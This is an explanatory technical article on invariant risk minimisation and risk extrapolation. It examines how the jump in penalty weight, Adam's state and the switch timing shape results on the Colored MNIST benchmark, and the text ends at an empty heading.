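# Raising the penalty weight during training in invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation

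## Invariance penalties and the Colored MNIST test

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and risk extrapolation (REx) train machine-learning models to work on data that differ from their training data. Both methods need training data from several sources, and both add to the training loss a penalty that grows when the model relies on patterns that change between sources. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed IRM in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Krueger, Caballero and colleagues proposed REx and compared it directly with IRM in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2021).

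The penalty weight, λ, sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary training loss. In the experiments that made these methods known, λ starts small and jumps to a very large value partway through training. The effect of that jump depends on what the penalties measure and on the test that most of the experiments use.

### Environments and spurious features

An environment is a data source with its own distribution. Two countries, two hospitals or two sets of measuring conditions can each supply one. The risk of a model $f$ in environment $e$ is its average loss there:

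$$R^e(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e),Y^e)\right]$$

where $X^e$ is the input, $Y^e$ the label and $\ell$ the loss function. Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It pools the examples from all environments and minimises the average loss over the pool, ignoring which example came from where.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example about photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a network can reach a low training error by using the background, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, and 90% of those from another. The difference between the two figures is evidence that the background is unreliable. Pooling the pictures hides this difference, so the background just looks like a good predictor. The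 background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes between environments. The shape of the animal is an invariant feature, because its relation to the label stays the same.

They also give an example that can be solved by hand. A variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, which equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance σ². $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$, which equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both variables puts a weight of 1/(σ²+1) on $X_1$ and σ²/(σ²+1) on $X_2$. The weight on $X_2$ is therefore 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10 and 0.95 in one where σ² is 20. When $X_1$ is the only predictor, its weight is exactly 1 in both environments.

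ERM nevertheless favours $X_2$ because, in the first environment, predicting from both variables gives an error variance of 0.91, against 10 for predicting from $X_1$ alone. This leads to very large errors only in a new environment where something has disturbed $X_2$, for instance by setting it to a million. An invariance penalty must therefore steer training towards a model that fits the training data worse, sometimes much worse, than the one ERM would find.

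### The goal of IRM and the two penalties

IRM divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The goal is to learn a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

The cow example shows why this condition rules out spurious features. If Φ passes on only the background, the best classifier in the first country should give less weight to green than the best classifier in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. One classifier can be best in both if Φ instead passes on the shape of the animal. For the usual loss functions, the condition means that the expected label for any given value of the features is the same in all environments where that value occurs.

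Taken literally, the goal is expensive to pursue, since checking whether a classifier is optimal in an environment is an optimisation problem of its own, nested inside the main one. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a loss that a network can minimise by ordinary gradient descent, which they named IRMv1:

$$L_{\text{IRMv1}}(\Phi)=\sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\|^2\right]$$

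The sum runs over the training environments. Φ now stands for the whole model, and $R^e(\Phi)$ is its risk in environment $e$. The classifier is reduced to a dummy scale factor $w$, which multiplies the model's output and is fixed at 1. The gradient measures how the risk in environment $e$ would change if $w$ moved slightly away from 1. If scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would lower that risk, the gradient is nonzero and adds to the penalty. The IRMv1 penalty is zero when rescaling would not lower the risk in any environment. This condition is weaker than the original goal because it rules out only improvements from rescaling, not from other changes to the classifier.

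REx has several variants. The one in common use is V-REx, whose penalty is the variance of the risks:

$$L_{\text{V-REx}}(\theta)=\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\{R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\}$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, $m$ the number of training environments and $R_e(\theta)$ the risk in environment $e$. Krueger and colleagues write the weight as β, which has the same role as λ in IRMv1. At λ = 0 either loss reduces to ERM, and as λ grows without limit, the only aim of V-REx is to make the risks equal. With two environments, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the two risks. Training can shrink that difference by lowering the risk in the harder environment or raising it in the easier one, and Krueger and colleagues accept the second as a necessary drawback.

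V-REx, unlike IRM, assumes that a good model has the same risk in every environment, which is false if the labels are noisier in one environment than in another. Krueger and colleagues found that REx performed poorly in such cases, while IRM performed adequately. V-REx did better than IRM when the mix of inputs also varied between environments, for example when some digits were more common in one than in the other. The standard test has neither complication.

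### How Colored MNIST works

MNIST is a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-class problem with a deliberately misleading colour, in three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
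3. Take the final label and flip it with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. Colour the image red if the outcome is 1 and green if it is 0.

The shape of the digit therefore agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% at test. We can calculate the accuracy of two simple rules from these figures, assuming that the two training environments have equal numbers of images and that the model reads the digits without error.

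| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Training average | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The label noise in the second step makes the test hard. Without it, shape would predict the label perfectly and ERM would not favour colour. The noise makes colour more predictive than shape in both training environments. A model that uses both features still cannot exceed 85% accuracy in training, because colour is more often correct when the two disagree.

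If the colour-only model minimises the pooled cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it gives its chosen class a probability of 0.85, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. Its risks in the two environments are about 0.51 and 0.34. The gradient with respect to the scale factor is 0.087 in the first environment and −0.087 in the second, so the IRMv1 penalty is 0.0075 in each. The variance of the two risks also happens to be 0.0075. The shape-only model gives its chosen class a probability of 0.75, which matches its accuracy in both environments, so its IRMv1 penalty and the variance of its risks are both zero.

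The shape-only model's average risk, however, is 0.56, against 0.42 for the colour-only model. The penalties are tiny compared with that gap, so a weight of 1 would change almost nothing. The shape-only model's IRMv1 loss falls below the colour-only model's once λ passes about 19, and its V-REx loss does so once λ passes about 37. The V-REx threshold is about twice as high because IRMv1 adds up the penalties of both environments.

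Even when λ exceeds those values, a network can mix the features, relying mostly on shape and a little on colour. While the reliance on colour is small, the reduction in risk grows in proportion to it and the penalty grows only with its square, so at any finite λ a little reliance on colour still lowers the total loss. Wang, He and Cui (2026) analyse this kind of behaviour in general in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, using a theory borrowed from the physics of phase transitions. They distinguish penalties that remove a spurious feature entirely at some finite strength from penalties that only shrink it. In their simplest model, where the weight on a feature is the product of two parameters, a penalty that grows with the square of that weight only shrinks the feature. Their result covers the end state of training and not how the optimiser reaches it, but it helps to explain why λ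 on Colored MNIST reaches tens of thousands.

### What the methods score

Krueger and colleagues kept the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had used and replaced only the penalty. Their table, which marks results obtained by tuning on the test environment, includes these accuracies:

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| Risk interpolation | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 22.3 ± 4.6 |
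| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| V-REx | 71.5 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |

The figures for ERM, IRM and the grayscale model are identical to those Arjovsky and colleagues published in 2019, which were averages over ten runs.

ERM behaves much like the colour-only rule, but its training accuracy is above 85%. That is more than colour and shape together can achieve, so the network must have memorised some of the training images. Risk interpolation, also known as group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the highest risk among the training environments. It hardly helps, because even in the worse training environment colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time and shape only 75%.

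The two invariance penalties lower training accuracy by about 16 points and raise test accuracy by about 50. V-REx and IRM differ by 1.8 points, less than the spread of IRM's runs, and Krueger and colleagues describe the results as similar. The grayscale model in the last row is the practical ceiling because it cannot use colour. It beats IRM by six points and V-REx by four. Arjovsky and colleagues call IRM's gap to the grayscale model slight, which seems an understatement, but on this evidence both penalties remove most of the network's dependence on colour.

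Researchers still use both the Colored MNIST test and the invariance penalties. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) builds its images the same way as Colored MNIST and presents them as a sequence in which the reliability of colour changes halfway through. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) combines IRMv1 with REx. It squares the IRMv1 gradient for each example before averaging, which lets it apply REx's extrapolation to the penalties instead of the risks.

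### The jump behind the results

Many papers call the schedule for λ "penalty annealing". The term is confusing because annealing in machine learning usually means lowering something, whereas IRM and V-REx raise the penalty weight. An appendix of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes experiments on Colored MNIST, uses "cosine annealing" in the ordinary sense, for a learning rate that decays during training. It also uses "penalty-annealing" for schedules of the penalty and describes these schedules as delicate.

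The formulas contain a single λ and do not show that it changes during training. The short program that Arjovsky and colleagues print at the end of their paper, for a small linear regression problem, does keep the balance fixed. It multiplies the ordinary error by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty as it is, which is equivalent to λ = 100,000 from the first step. On Colored MNIST, the usual settings include a switch time, the training step or epoch at which λ jumps. *DivIL* (2025), a study of models that discard too much when trained for invariance, gives a typical set for IRM, with a switch time of 190, a penalty weight of about 91,257 and 501 epochs. These numbers came from a random search over 50 trials, and the study took its settings for IRM, V-REx and a third method unchanged from earlier code.

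Results in a table comparing loss functions also depend on when the penalty weight jumps during training, which neither the IRM nor the REx loss determines. Krueger and colleagues inherited their schedule along with the rest of their settings, and found that the hyperparameters controlling it were "of critical importance" for both methods.

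## Setting up the jump in penalty weight

The code that Arjovsky and colleagues published for Colored MNIST raises λ in a single step, from 1 to about 91,257, after 190 of 501 updates. Later papers describe and copy this schedule slightly differently, and some of the differences affect how the network trains after the jump.

### The original training loop

The network has two hidden layers of 390 units each. Every update uses all 50,000 training images, 25,000 from each environment, so one step is also one epoch. In outline, the loop is:

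```
for step = 0 to 500:
    for each training environment e:
        risk[e]    = average cross-entropy of the model on e
        penalty[e] = (derivative of risk[e] with respect to w, at w = 1)^2

    weight = 1 if step < 190, otherwise 91257
    loss   = mean(risk) + 0.0011 * (sum of squared parameters)
             + weight * mean(penalty)

    if weight > 1:
        loss = loss / weight

    update the parameters with Adam
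```

The code averages the risks and penalties over the two environments, whereas the IRMv1 formula sums them, but the balance between risk and penalty is the same. The term with the squared parameters is L2 regularisation, a standard way to discourage large parameters. Adam is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes.

The original code uses a penalty weight of 1 for the first 190 updates. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) adapted it for their experiments in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* and also use 1. But according to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the network and settings, the penalty applies only after 190 steps. An independent version on GitHub, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, also describes the original as starting at a weight of 0.

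On Colored MNIST, starting with a penalty weight of 1 instead of 0 makes little difference. It lowers the probability that the best colour-only model gives its predicted class from 0.85 to about 0.845, so the first phase is effectively ERM. The starting value does matter when searching over λ, because if the final weight is below 1, the penalty weight decreases after the first phase instead of increasing.

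After the switch, the code multiplies the penalty by 91,257 and then, at the end of the loop, divides the whole loss by 91,257. The penalty's coefficient is therefore 1 in both phases, while the risk's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.000011, which almost removes the incentive to fit the labels. The short linear-regression program in the IRM paper has nearly the same balance between risk and penalty, but from the first step.

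The L2 regularisation term shrinks by the same factor. With the code's random initial parameters, it starts at about 0.87, more than the cross-entropy of a model that gives both classes equal probability (0.69). The regularisation term is a substantial part of the loss in the first phase but negligible next to the penalty in the second.

### What the division does under Adam

A comment in the code gives the purpose of the division as keeping gradients in a reasonable range. Whether it helps depends on Adam, which already adjusts its steps to the size of the gradients. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. With the usual settings, its update at step $t$ is:

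$$m_t=0.9\,m_{t-1}+0.1\,g_t,\qquad v_t=0.999\,v_{t-1}+0.001\,g_t^2$$

$$\Delta\theta_t=-\eta\,\frac{m_t/(1-0.9^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-0.999^t)}}$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient and η is the learning rate. The terms $1-0.9^t$ and $1-0.999^t$ correct for both averages starting at zero. Adam also adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which we can ignore.

Multiplying the loss by a constant scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the update stays the same. Dividing the loss by λ would therefore have no effect if λ were 91,257 from the first step. It has an effect only because λ changes during training, while the running averages still contain gradients from before the change. Most of the content of $m$ is replaced within about 20 updates, but $v$ takes a thousand or more, and only 311 updates follow the change. At the last update, gradients from the first phase still account for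 32% of the weight in $v$.

The colour-only model shows how large the change in the gradients can be. Suppose its only adjustable number is $a$, the log-odds it gives to the label matching the colour. ERM raises $a$ from 0 to 1.73, a probability of 0.85. The gradient of the risk has a size of 0.35 at the start and shrinks to zero as $a$ approaches 1.73. At that point the gradient of the averaged IRMv1 penalty is 0.0087, or about 790 once multiplied by λ.

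Without the division, the gradient jumps from at most 0.35 to 790, and $v$ is far too small for the new gradient. If the gradient is constant within each phase, Adam's first update after the switch is 1.3 times the learning rate. The updates grow to 2.8 times the learning rate about 13 steps later and stay above twice the learning rate until about the 55th. Adam's steps therefore become at most about three times larger, even though the gradient becomes thousands of times larger. A longer first phase would raise the peak, to 6.6 times the learning rate after several thousand updates, because the old gradients would then weigh more heavily in $v$.

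With the division, the gradient instead falls from 0.35 to 0.0087, which leaves $v$ too large. Under the same assumption, the old gradient outweighs the new one in $m$ for about 35 updates, so the model at first keeps moving in the direction ERM was taking it. After that, the steps are only about 4% of the learning rate until the end of the run. The real slowdown is smaller, because the gradients of the risk shrink well before the switch.

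The division therefore replaces a short run of large steps with a long run of small ones, and it is not obvious which is better. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* found the division unhelpful in some settings, so it effectively treated the division as another hyperparameter, running IRM with and without it and reporting the higher accuracy.

### Resetting Adam at the switch

A more direct solution is to discard the running averages when λ jumps, as is done in DomainBed, the test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. After a reset, $m$ and $v$ are computed only from gradients of the new loss. The first update then changes every parameter by the learning rate, however much the gradients have grown or shrunk. The length of the first phase no longer affects the size of the steps. Dividing the loss at the same moment becomes redundant,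 because a constant factor cancels out of the update.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) followed this practice on Colored MNIST in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*. They found that a reset after ERM pretraining can improve IRMv1's performance, while V-REx does not need one. They mention this in their experimental settings without giving accuracies for the comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

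The size of the jump does not seem to explain why the two penalties differ. For the colour-only model at $a$ = 1.73, the V-REx penalty has the same gradient as the averaged IRMv1 penalty, 0.0087. What differs is the path from there to $a$ = 0, where the model ignores colour. Writing σ for the function that turns log-odds into a probability, the two penalties are:

$$\text{V-REx: } 0.0025\,a^2\qquad\qquad \text{IRMv1: } a^2\left[(\sigma(a)-0.85)^2+0.0025\right]$$

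The V-REx penalty falls steadily to zero as $a$ shrinks. The IRMv1 penalty dips from 0.0075 to 0.0071 at about $a$ = 1.65, rises to 0.018 near $a$ = 0.8, then falls to zero. Small steps could leave the model in that shallow dip, and the larger steps that follow a reset might help it get out. This is only a guess at the cause. A real network can also lower the penalty by relying more on shape, which the one-number model cannot do.

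Another option is to reset only part of Adam's state. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) studies a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where the training problem changes repeatedly and the size of the gradients can change with it. Its method, Adam-Rel, resets the step counter $t$ to 0 at each change but keeps $m$ and $v$. If the gradient has grown a lot, the next update is then about the size of the learning rate. If the gradient has not changed, the formula above gives an update of only about a third of the learning rate. The steps then shrink further, to about 15% of the learning rate at the 12th update, before slowly growing back. Adam-Rel would prevent the burst of large steps when λ jumps and the code does not divide the loss. It would help less when the code does divide the loss, because $v$ would still include the old, larger gradients. The paper does not test invariance penalties.

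Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes steps proportional to the gradient, so the scale of the loss matters much more than with Adam. At the original learning rate of 0.00049, the undivided gradient of 790 would change $a$ by 0.39 in one update, and the divided gradient would change it by 0.000004. Both would need a different learning rate. Chen and colleagues' own method adjusts the penalty weights during training. They switched from Adam to SGD with momentum after pretraining because Adam interfered with the direction of the updates. They found that SGD needed a larger learning rate, and tried 0.01 and 0.1.

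### Jumps, ramps and pretraining

The single jump from 1 is one of several possible schedules. Another is ERM pretraining, which leaves out the penalty until the switch. On Colored MNIST the two are nearly equivalent, because a weight of 1 has little effect. ERM pretraining is easier to describe, and one pretrained network can be the starting point for many values of λ or for different penalties.

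*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* contrasts the original jump in λ with a ramp, which raises λ gradually, and suggests that the important thing is for training to start effectively as ERM. It also asks readers for hyperparameters that would make training stable.

Whether a ramp gives training an ERM phase depends on its shape. For example, a linear ramp from 1 to 91,257 over the first 200 epochs adds about 456 to λ per epoch. Within the first epoch, λ passes the threshold of about 19 above which the shape-only model has the lower IRMv1 loss. This ramp is therefore much closer to applying a strong penalty from the start than to a jump at epoch 190.

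A ramp that multiplies λ by the same factor in each epoch has to raise it by about 5.9% per epoch to cover the same range in 200 epochs, and λ passes 19 at around epoch 52. This leaves time for ERM and avoids a sudden change for Adam, since the gradients grow by only a few per cent at a time. The linear ramp does not avoid the sudden change, because it multiplies λ by more than 400 in its first epoch.

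### Published switch times

The table compares the original settings with those of four later papers. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) kept the original switch time but ran IRM for twice as long.

| Source | Switch | Length of run | Switch as share of run | λ after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues, published code | step 190 | 501 steps | 38% | 91,257 |
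| *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* | step 190 | 500 steps | 38% | 91,257 |
| Ahuja and colleagues | step 190 | 1,000 steps | 19% | 10,000, 33,000, 66,000 or 100,000 |
| Kamath and colleagues | random step from 50 to 250 | 501 steps | 10–50% | random, from 100 to 1,000,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | epoch 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 | 500 epochs | 0–50% | 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 |

The original values, 190 and 91,257, have no theoretical meaning despite their apparent precision. They lie well inside the ranges from which Kamath and colleagues drew their own settings. Their λ was as likely to fall between 100 and 10,000 as between 10,000 and 1,000,000. Chen and colleagues instead tried every combination of six pretraining lengths and five weights. They ran each of the 30 settings ten times, so a single method took 300 training runs. A pretraining length of 0 means the full penalty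 applies from the first epoch.

The same step number can also mean very different amounts of training. In the original code, the network has processed each training image 190 times by step 190. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* uses batches of 256 images, so 190 steps cover about 49,000 images, or roughly one pass through the data. Ahuja and colleagues use batches of 512, which brings the total to about 97,000. Both totals double if each environment supplies its own batch. A network that has processed each image once or twice has had far less opportunity to memorise individual images than one that has processed each 190 times.

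The learning rate also affects how far parameters can move before the switch. When a parameter's gradients keep the same sign, Adam moves it by about the learning rate in each update. At the original learning rate, 190 updates can move a parameter by about 0.09. Kamath and colleagues drew learning rates between about 0.0003 and 0.003. Across their range of switch times, a parameter could move by anywhere from 0.016 to 0.79, a fiftyfold range. Anyone who copies a switch time should therefore copy the batch size and learning rate too.

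Even a faithful copy may fail on different data, because the IRMv1 penalty does not always favour the invariant feature. Kamath and colleagues show this with a simplified Colored MNIST in which shape and colour are one bit each and the loss is the squared error. With the usual 25% label noise, the model that minimises the risk at zero penalty uses only shape. When they reduce the label noise to 10% and let colour disagree with the label 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other, the model that minimises the risk at zero penalty uses colour as well. This model has a loss of 0.38 when colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, against 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the shape-only model. Changing the switch time cannot fix this, because the penalty is also zero for the model that uses colour.

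### What a wide random search covers

DomainBed has to handle many datasets, so it cannot rely on settings tuned for Colored MNIST. The alternative is to draw the switch time and λ at random from wide ranges. Suppose that the search draws the switch step log-uniformly from 1 to 10,000, which gives each tenfold range the same probability, and that a run lasts 5,000 steps. The chance that the switch step lies beyond the end of the run is:

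$$\frac{\log_{10}10{,}000-\log_{10}5{,}000}{\log_{10}10{,}000-\log_{10}1}=\frac{0.301}{4}\approx 7.5\%$$

In those runs λ never changes, so the value drawn for it has no effect. In half of the draws, the switch comes within the first 100 steps, or 2% of the run.

Suppose also that the search draws λ log-uniformly from 0.1 to 100,000 and that the weight before the switch is 1, as in the original code. One of the six tenfold ranges then lies below 1, so a sixth of the draws lower the penalty weight at the switch. With both problems combined, about 23% of runs never strengthen the penalty and are effectively ERM runs labelled as IRM or V-REx.

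Few of the remaining draws resemble the settings in the table. The probability of a switch between 10% and 50% of the way through the run is 17.5%, and the probability of a λ of at least 10,000 is one sixth. Both occur in 2.9% of draws, so a search of 20 random settings has a 55% chance of including no such combination. On Colored MNIST, a poor result from such a search could therefore mean only that none of the 20 runs combined a long enough ERM phase with a strong enough penalty. This would not matter much on a dataset where a smaller penalty or an earlier switch works just as well.

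## Why a large penalty at the start stops learning

A network trained with the full penalty weight from the first update usually learns almost nothing useful. Krueger and colleagues proposed an explanation in an appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. It works well for the IRMv1 penalty, where a short calculation reproduces the effect and a later paper proves a version of it, but it is less complete for V-REx.

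### The two-stage hypothesis

According to the hypothesis, successful training with either penalty has two stages. In the first, the network learns features that predict the label, whether or not they are stable. In the second, the penalty selects the stable features or makes the existing ones more stable.

Both penalties are zero for a model that has learned nothing. For example, a model that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 for every image has a risk of 0.69 in every environment, so the risks have no variance. Its logit is always zero, so rescaling the logit changes nothing. Krueger and colleagues argue that a strong penalty applied before the network has any predictive features pushes it towards a constant output like this, which impedes further learning.

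The evidence comes from ordinary training on Colored MNIST. After a few epochs, the network reaches about 85% accuracy in training and 15% at test, close to what the colour-only rule would give. Its accuracy on grayscale images, where colour cannot help, continues to improve after that, so the network is still learning about shape well after it has learned to use colour. If the penalty rises too soon, the network will have learned little about shape for the penalty to select.

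Krueger and colleagues describe this evidence as observational. They formed the hypothesis from Colored MNIST runs, so the same runs cannot be used to test it. They left experiments on a different task to future work. Their hypothesis also covers raising the penalty weight too late, once the network has begun to memorise images.

### A barrier in the IRMv1 loss

A worked example with one feature and one trainable parameter is enough to show how IRMv1 could stop learning, though it doesn't describe a real network.

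Suppose that the feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, and let $a$ be the logit, the log-odds that the model gives to the label the feature indicates. The model gives that label a probability of σ(a), where σ is again the function that turns log-odds into a probability. Its risk, and the derivative of that risk with respect to the dummy scale factor $w$, are:

$$R(a)=\ln(1+e^{a})-pa,\qquad \left.\frac{d}{dw}R(wa)\right|_{w=1}=a\,(\sigma(a)-p)$$

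The IRMv1 penalty is the square of this derivative. It is zero when $a$ = 0. It is also zero when σ(a) = $p$, because the model is then calibrated, meaning that its predicted probability equals the frequency with which it is right.

For shape on Colored MNIST, $p$ is 0.75 and the calibrated logit is ln 3, about 1.10. Training has to move $a$ from 0 to 1.10, and along the way the penalty rises to a peak of about 0.0041, near $a$ = 0.52, and then falls.

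At a weight of 1, this peak is negligible next to the starting loss of 0.69, but at a weight of 91,257 it adds about 370 to the loss. Crossing it lowers the risk only from 0.69 to 0.56.

To find where the model stops, we can differentiate the total loss, $L(a)=R(a)+\lambda a^2(\sigma(a)-p)^2$:

$$\frac{dL}{da}=(\sigma(a)-p)\left[1-2\lambda a\left(p-\sigma(a)-a\,\sigma'(a)\right)\right]$$

Here σ′ is the slope of σ. Training stops when either factor is zero. The first factor is zero at the calibrated logit. When $a$ is small and $p$ = 0.75, the expression in the inner brackets is close to 0.25, so the second factor is zero at about $a$ = 2/λ. Gradient descent starting from $a$ = 0 with small steps reaches that point first and stops there.

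| λ | Weighted penalty at its peak | Where the logit stops | Probability given to the indicated label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.021 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 0.0020 | 0.5005 |
| 10,000 | 41 | 0.00020 | 0.50005 |
| 91,257 | 370 | 0.000022 | 0.500005 |

When λ is below about 16, the loss falls all the way along the path from 0 to 1.10. Above that value, there is a stopping point close to zero. But the shape-only model has a lower IRMv1 loss than the colour-only model only when λ is above about 19, so no constant weight in this illustration both favours shape and leaves a clear path to it. At λ = 19 the obstacle is a rise of only about 0.005 in the loss, which an optimiser with momentum might cross, but it could not cross the obstacle at the weights people use on Colored MNIST.

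Training with a small λ first and then jumping to a large one avoids this problem. While λ is small, the penalty has little effect, so ERM can raise the shape logit past 0.52 (a probability of 0.63), where the penalty peaks. Beyond that point, the penalty falls as the logit grows, so a large λ pushes the logit towards 1.10 instead of back to zero.

In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen and colleagues describe the general problem as a conflict between gradients, in which a change that lowers the ordinary loss raises the penalty. They found such conflicts for several invariance penalties and at various weights, and note that too strong a penalty can prevent a model from learning all the patterns it needs. In the one-feature model, the conflict occurs from 0 to 0.52. From 0.52 to 1.10, the risk and the penalty fall together.

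### Why the penalty has two zeros

The trap comes partly from how Arjovsky and colleagues measured invariance. They first considered the distance between the model's classifier and the best classifier for each environment. In their linear example, this distance jumps at the invariant solution and shrinks towards zero as the representation gives more weight to the spurious variable. The gradient penalty has neither problem, and its minimum is easy to reach in that example. But they warned that the penalty is not convex for general representations, so it can have separate local minima.

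When logits are near zero, a penalty on the distance between 1 and the scale factor that calibrates them would be large. A logit of 0.001, for example, needs a scale factor of about 1,100. IRMv1 instead penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the scale factor at 1, which is tiny here because slightly rescaling a tiny output changes almost nothing. A nearly constant model therefore scores as nearly invariant.

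*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) describes the same difficulty for the strict version of the constraint, in which the gradient must be exactly zero in every environment. In an example with two features, only four isolated models satisfy the constraint: the invariant solution, the model that always outputs zero, and two models that use the spurious feature. One of these last two has a lower training loss than the invariant solution. In training runs from various starting points, most paths do not end at the invariant solution. Training can therefore stop at wrong solutions other than the zero output, and where it stops depends partly on the starting point.

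The theory of Wang and colleagues gives another way to describe the barrier. For small values of $a$ and $p$ = 0.75, the one-feature penalty is approximately:

$$\frac{a^2}{16}-\frac{a^3}{8}+\frac{a^4}{16}$$

The first term makes the penalty rise from zero, and the negative second term brings it down again. Wang and colleagues write a feature's weight as a product, which doubles each power. They find the same pattern for IRM, with a positive fourth-order term, a negative sixth-order term and a positive eighth-order term.

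Such a penalty shrinks a feature but hardly affects whether it starts to grow. The same is true in the one-feature model, where the logit leaves zero at every λ. At very large penalty weights, however, the distinction hardly matters, because a feature that stops growing at 0.000022 is of little use.

### From tiny outputs to poor accuracy

A model that stops near zero can still be accurate, because accuracy depends only on which class has the higher probability. A model with a shape logit of 0.000022 would still be right 75% of the time. The barrier therefore explains why the network's confidence stays low, but not, by itself, why its test accuracy is poor.

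Adding colour to the calculation does not immediately help. Let $s$ be the shape logit and $c$ the colour logit, and suppose that the model adds them. Near zero, the average IRMv1 loss over the two training environments is approximately:

$$0.69-\frac{u_1+u_2}{4}+\frac{\lambda}{8}\left(u_1^2+u_2^2\right),\qquad u_1=0.5s+0.6c,\quad u_2=0.5s+0.8c$$

This is lowest when $u_1$ and $u_2$ both equal 1/λ, which gives $c$ = 0 and $s$ = 2/λ. The best model near zero therefore uses only shape and would have 75% accuracy at test time.

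An optimiser is unlikely to find that exact point. The loss near zero forms a long, narrow valley. Along its floor, the penalty hardly changes when the shape logit rises by 1 and the colour logit falls by about 0.7. The curvature across the valley is more than 200 times the curvature along it, so gradient descent moves quickly to the floor and then very slowly towards the lowest point. Adam's steps are also too large. At the original learning rate, one step changes a parameter by about 0.0005, more than 20 times the distance from zero to the stopping point.

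The network's initial outputs add to the problem because they vary from image to image for reasons unrelated to the label, which corresponds to $p$ = 0.5 in the one-feature model. There, the two zeros of the penalty coincide at $a$ = 0, so the penalty can fall only if the outputs shrink. Once all the outputs are tiny, small leftover differences between images could decide which class the network predicts, which would give an accuracy near 50%. This is a conjecture about real networks that the calculation does not prove.

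If learning stops because the network shrinks its outputs, a network that cannot shrink them should be easier to train. This is one reason to try batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a fixed spread, instead of suddenly raising the penalty weight during training.

### A weaker trap for V-REx

The same calculation gives a different result for V-REx. A colour-only model has a penalty of 0.0025$a^2$, as before, but a shape-only model has none, whatever its logit, so the penalty does not stop the shape logit from rising from 0 to 1.10. The penalty also does not shrink random initial outputs if they raise the risk equally in both environments.

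Training with the full penalty weight from the first step does not work well, as the experiments below show. It should work well if a network could adjust its shape and colour logits separately, because at λ = 91,257 V-REx would then hold the colour logit at about 0.001 while the shape logit rose freely to 1.10.

A low penalty near zero therefore traps a model only if the penalty also rises in the directions the network can easily move. For V-REx, this requires features that mix colour and shape.

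From the start of training, the network has features that respond to both shape and colour, because each image has a red and a green channel and the digit appears in only one of them. For example, a first-layer unit that detects a vertical stroke in the red channel responds to the digit's shape and its colour. Strengthening that unit changes how much the model relies on both.

Suppose a single number θ raises the shape logit and the colour logit by the same amount. Near θ = 0, the risk falls by 0.6θ and the V-REx penalty rises by 0.0025λθ², so the model stops at θ = 120/λ, which is 0.0013 when λ is 91,257. V-REx can therefore keep a model that uses both features near θ = 0, though IRMv1 would stop the same model even earlier, at about 0.8/λ.

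A network could in principle combine its units so that their responses to colour cancel out, for example by adding the response of a red stroke detector to that of a green one. Under a heavy penalty, it would have to change both units in step to build such a combination. The gradient of the penalty exceeds the gradient of the risk once the colour logit passes about 0.001, so most updates would correct small imbalances in colour instead of helping the network learn shape. This seems a plausible reason for V-REx to fail, but neither the calculation nor the evidence from Krueger and colleagues establishes it.

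### Experiments from random initialisation

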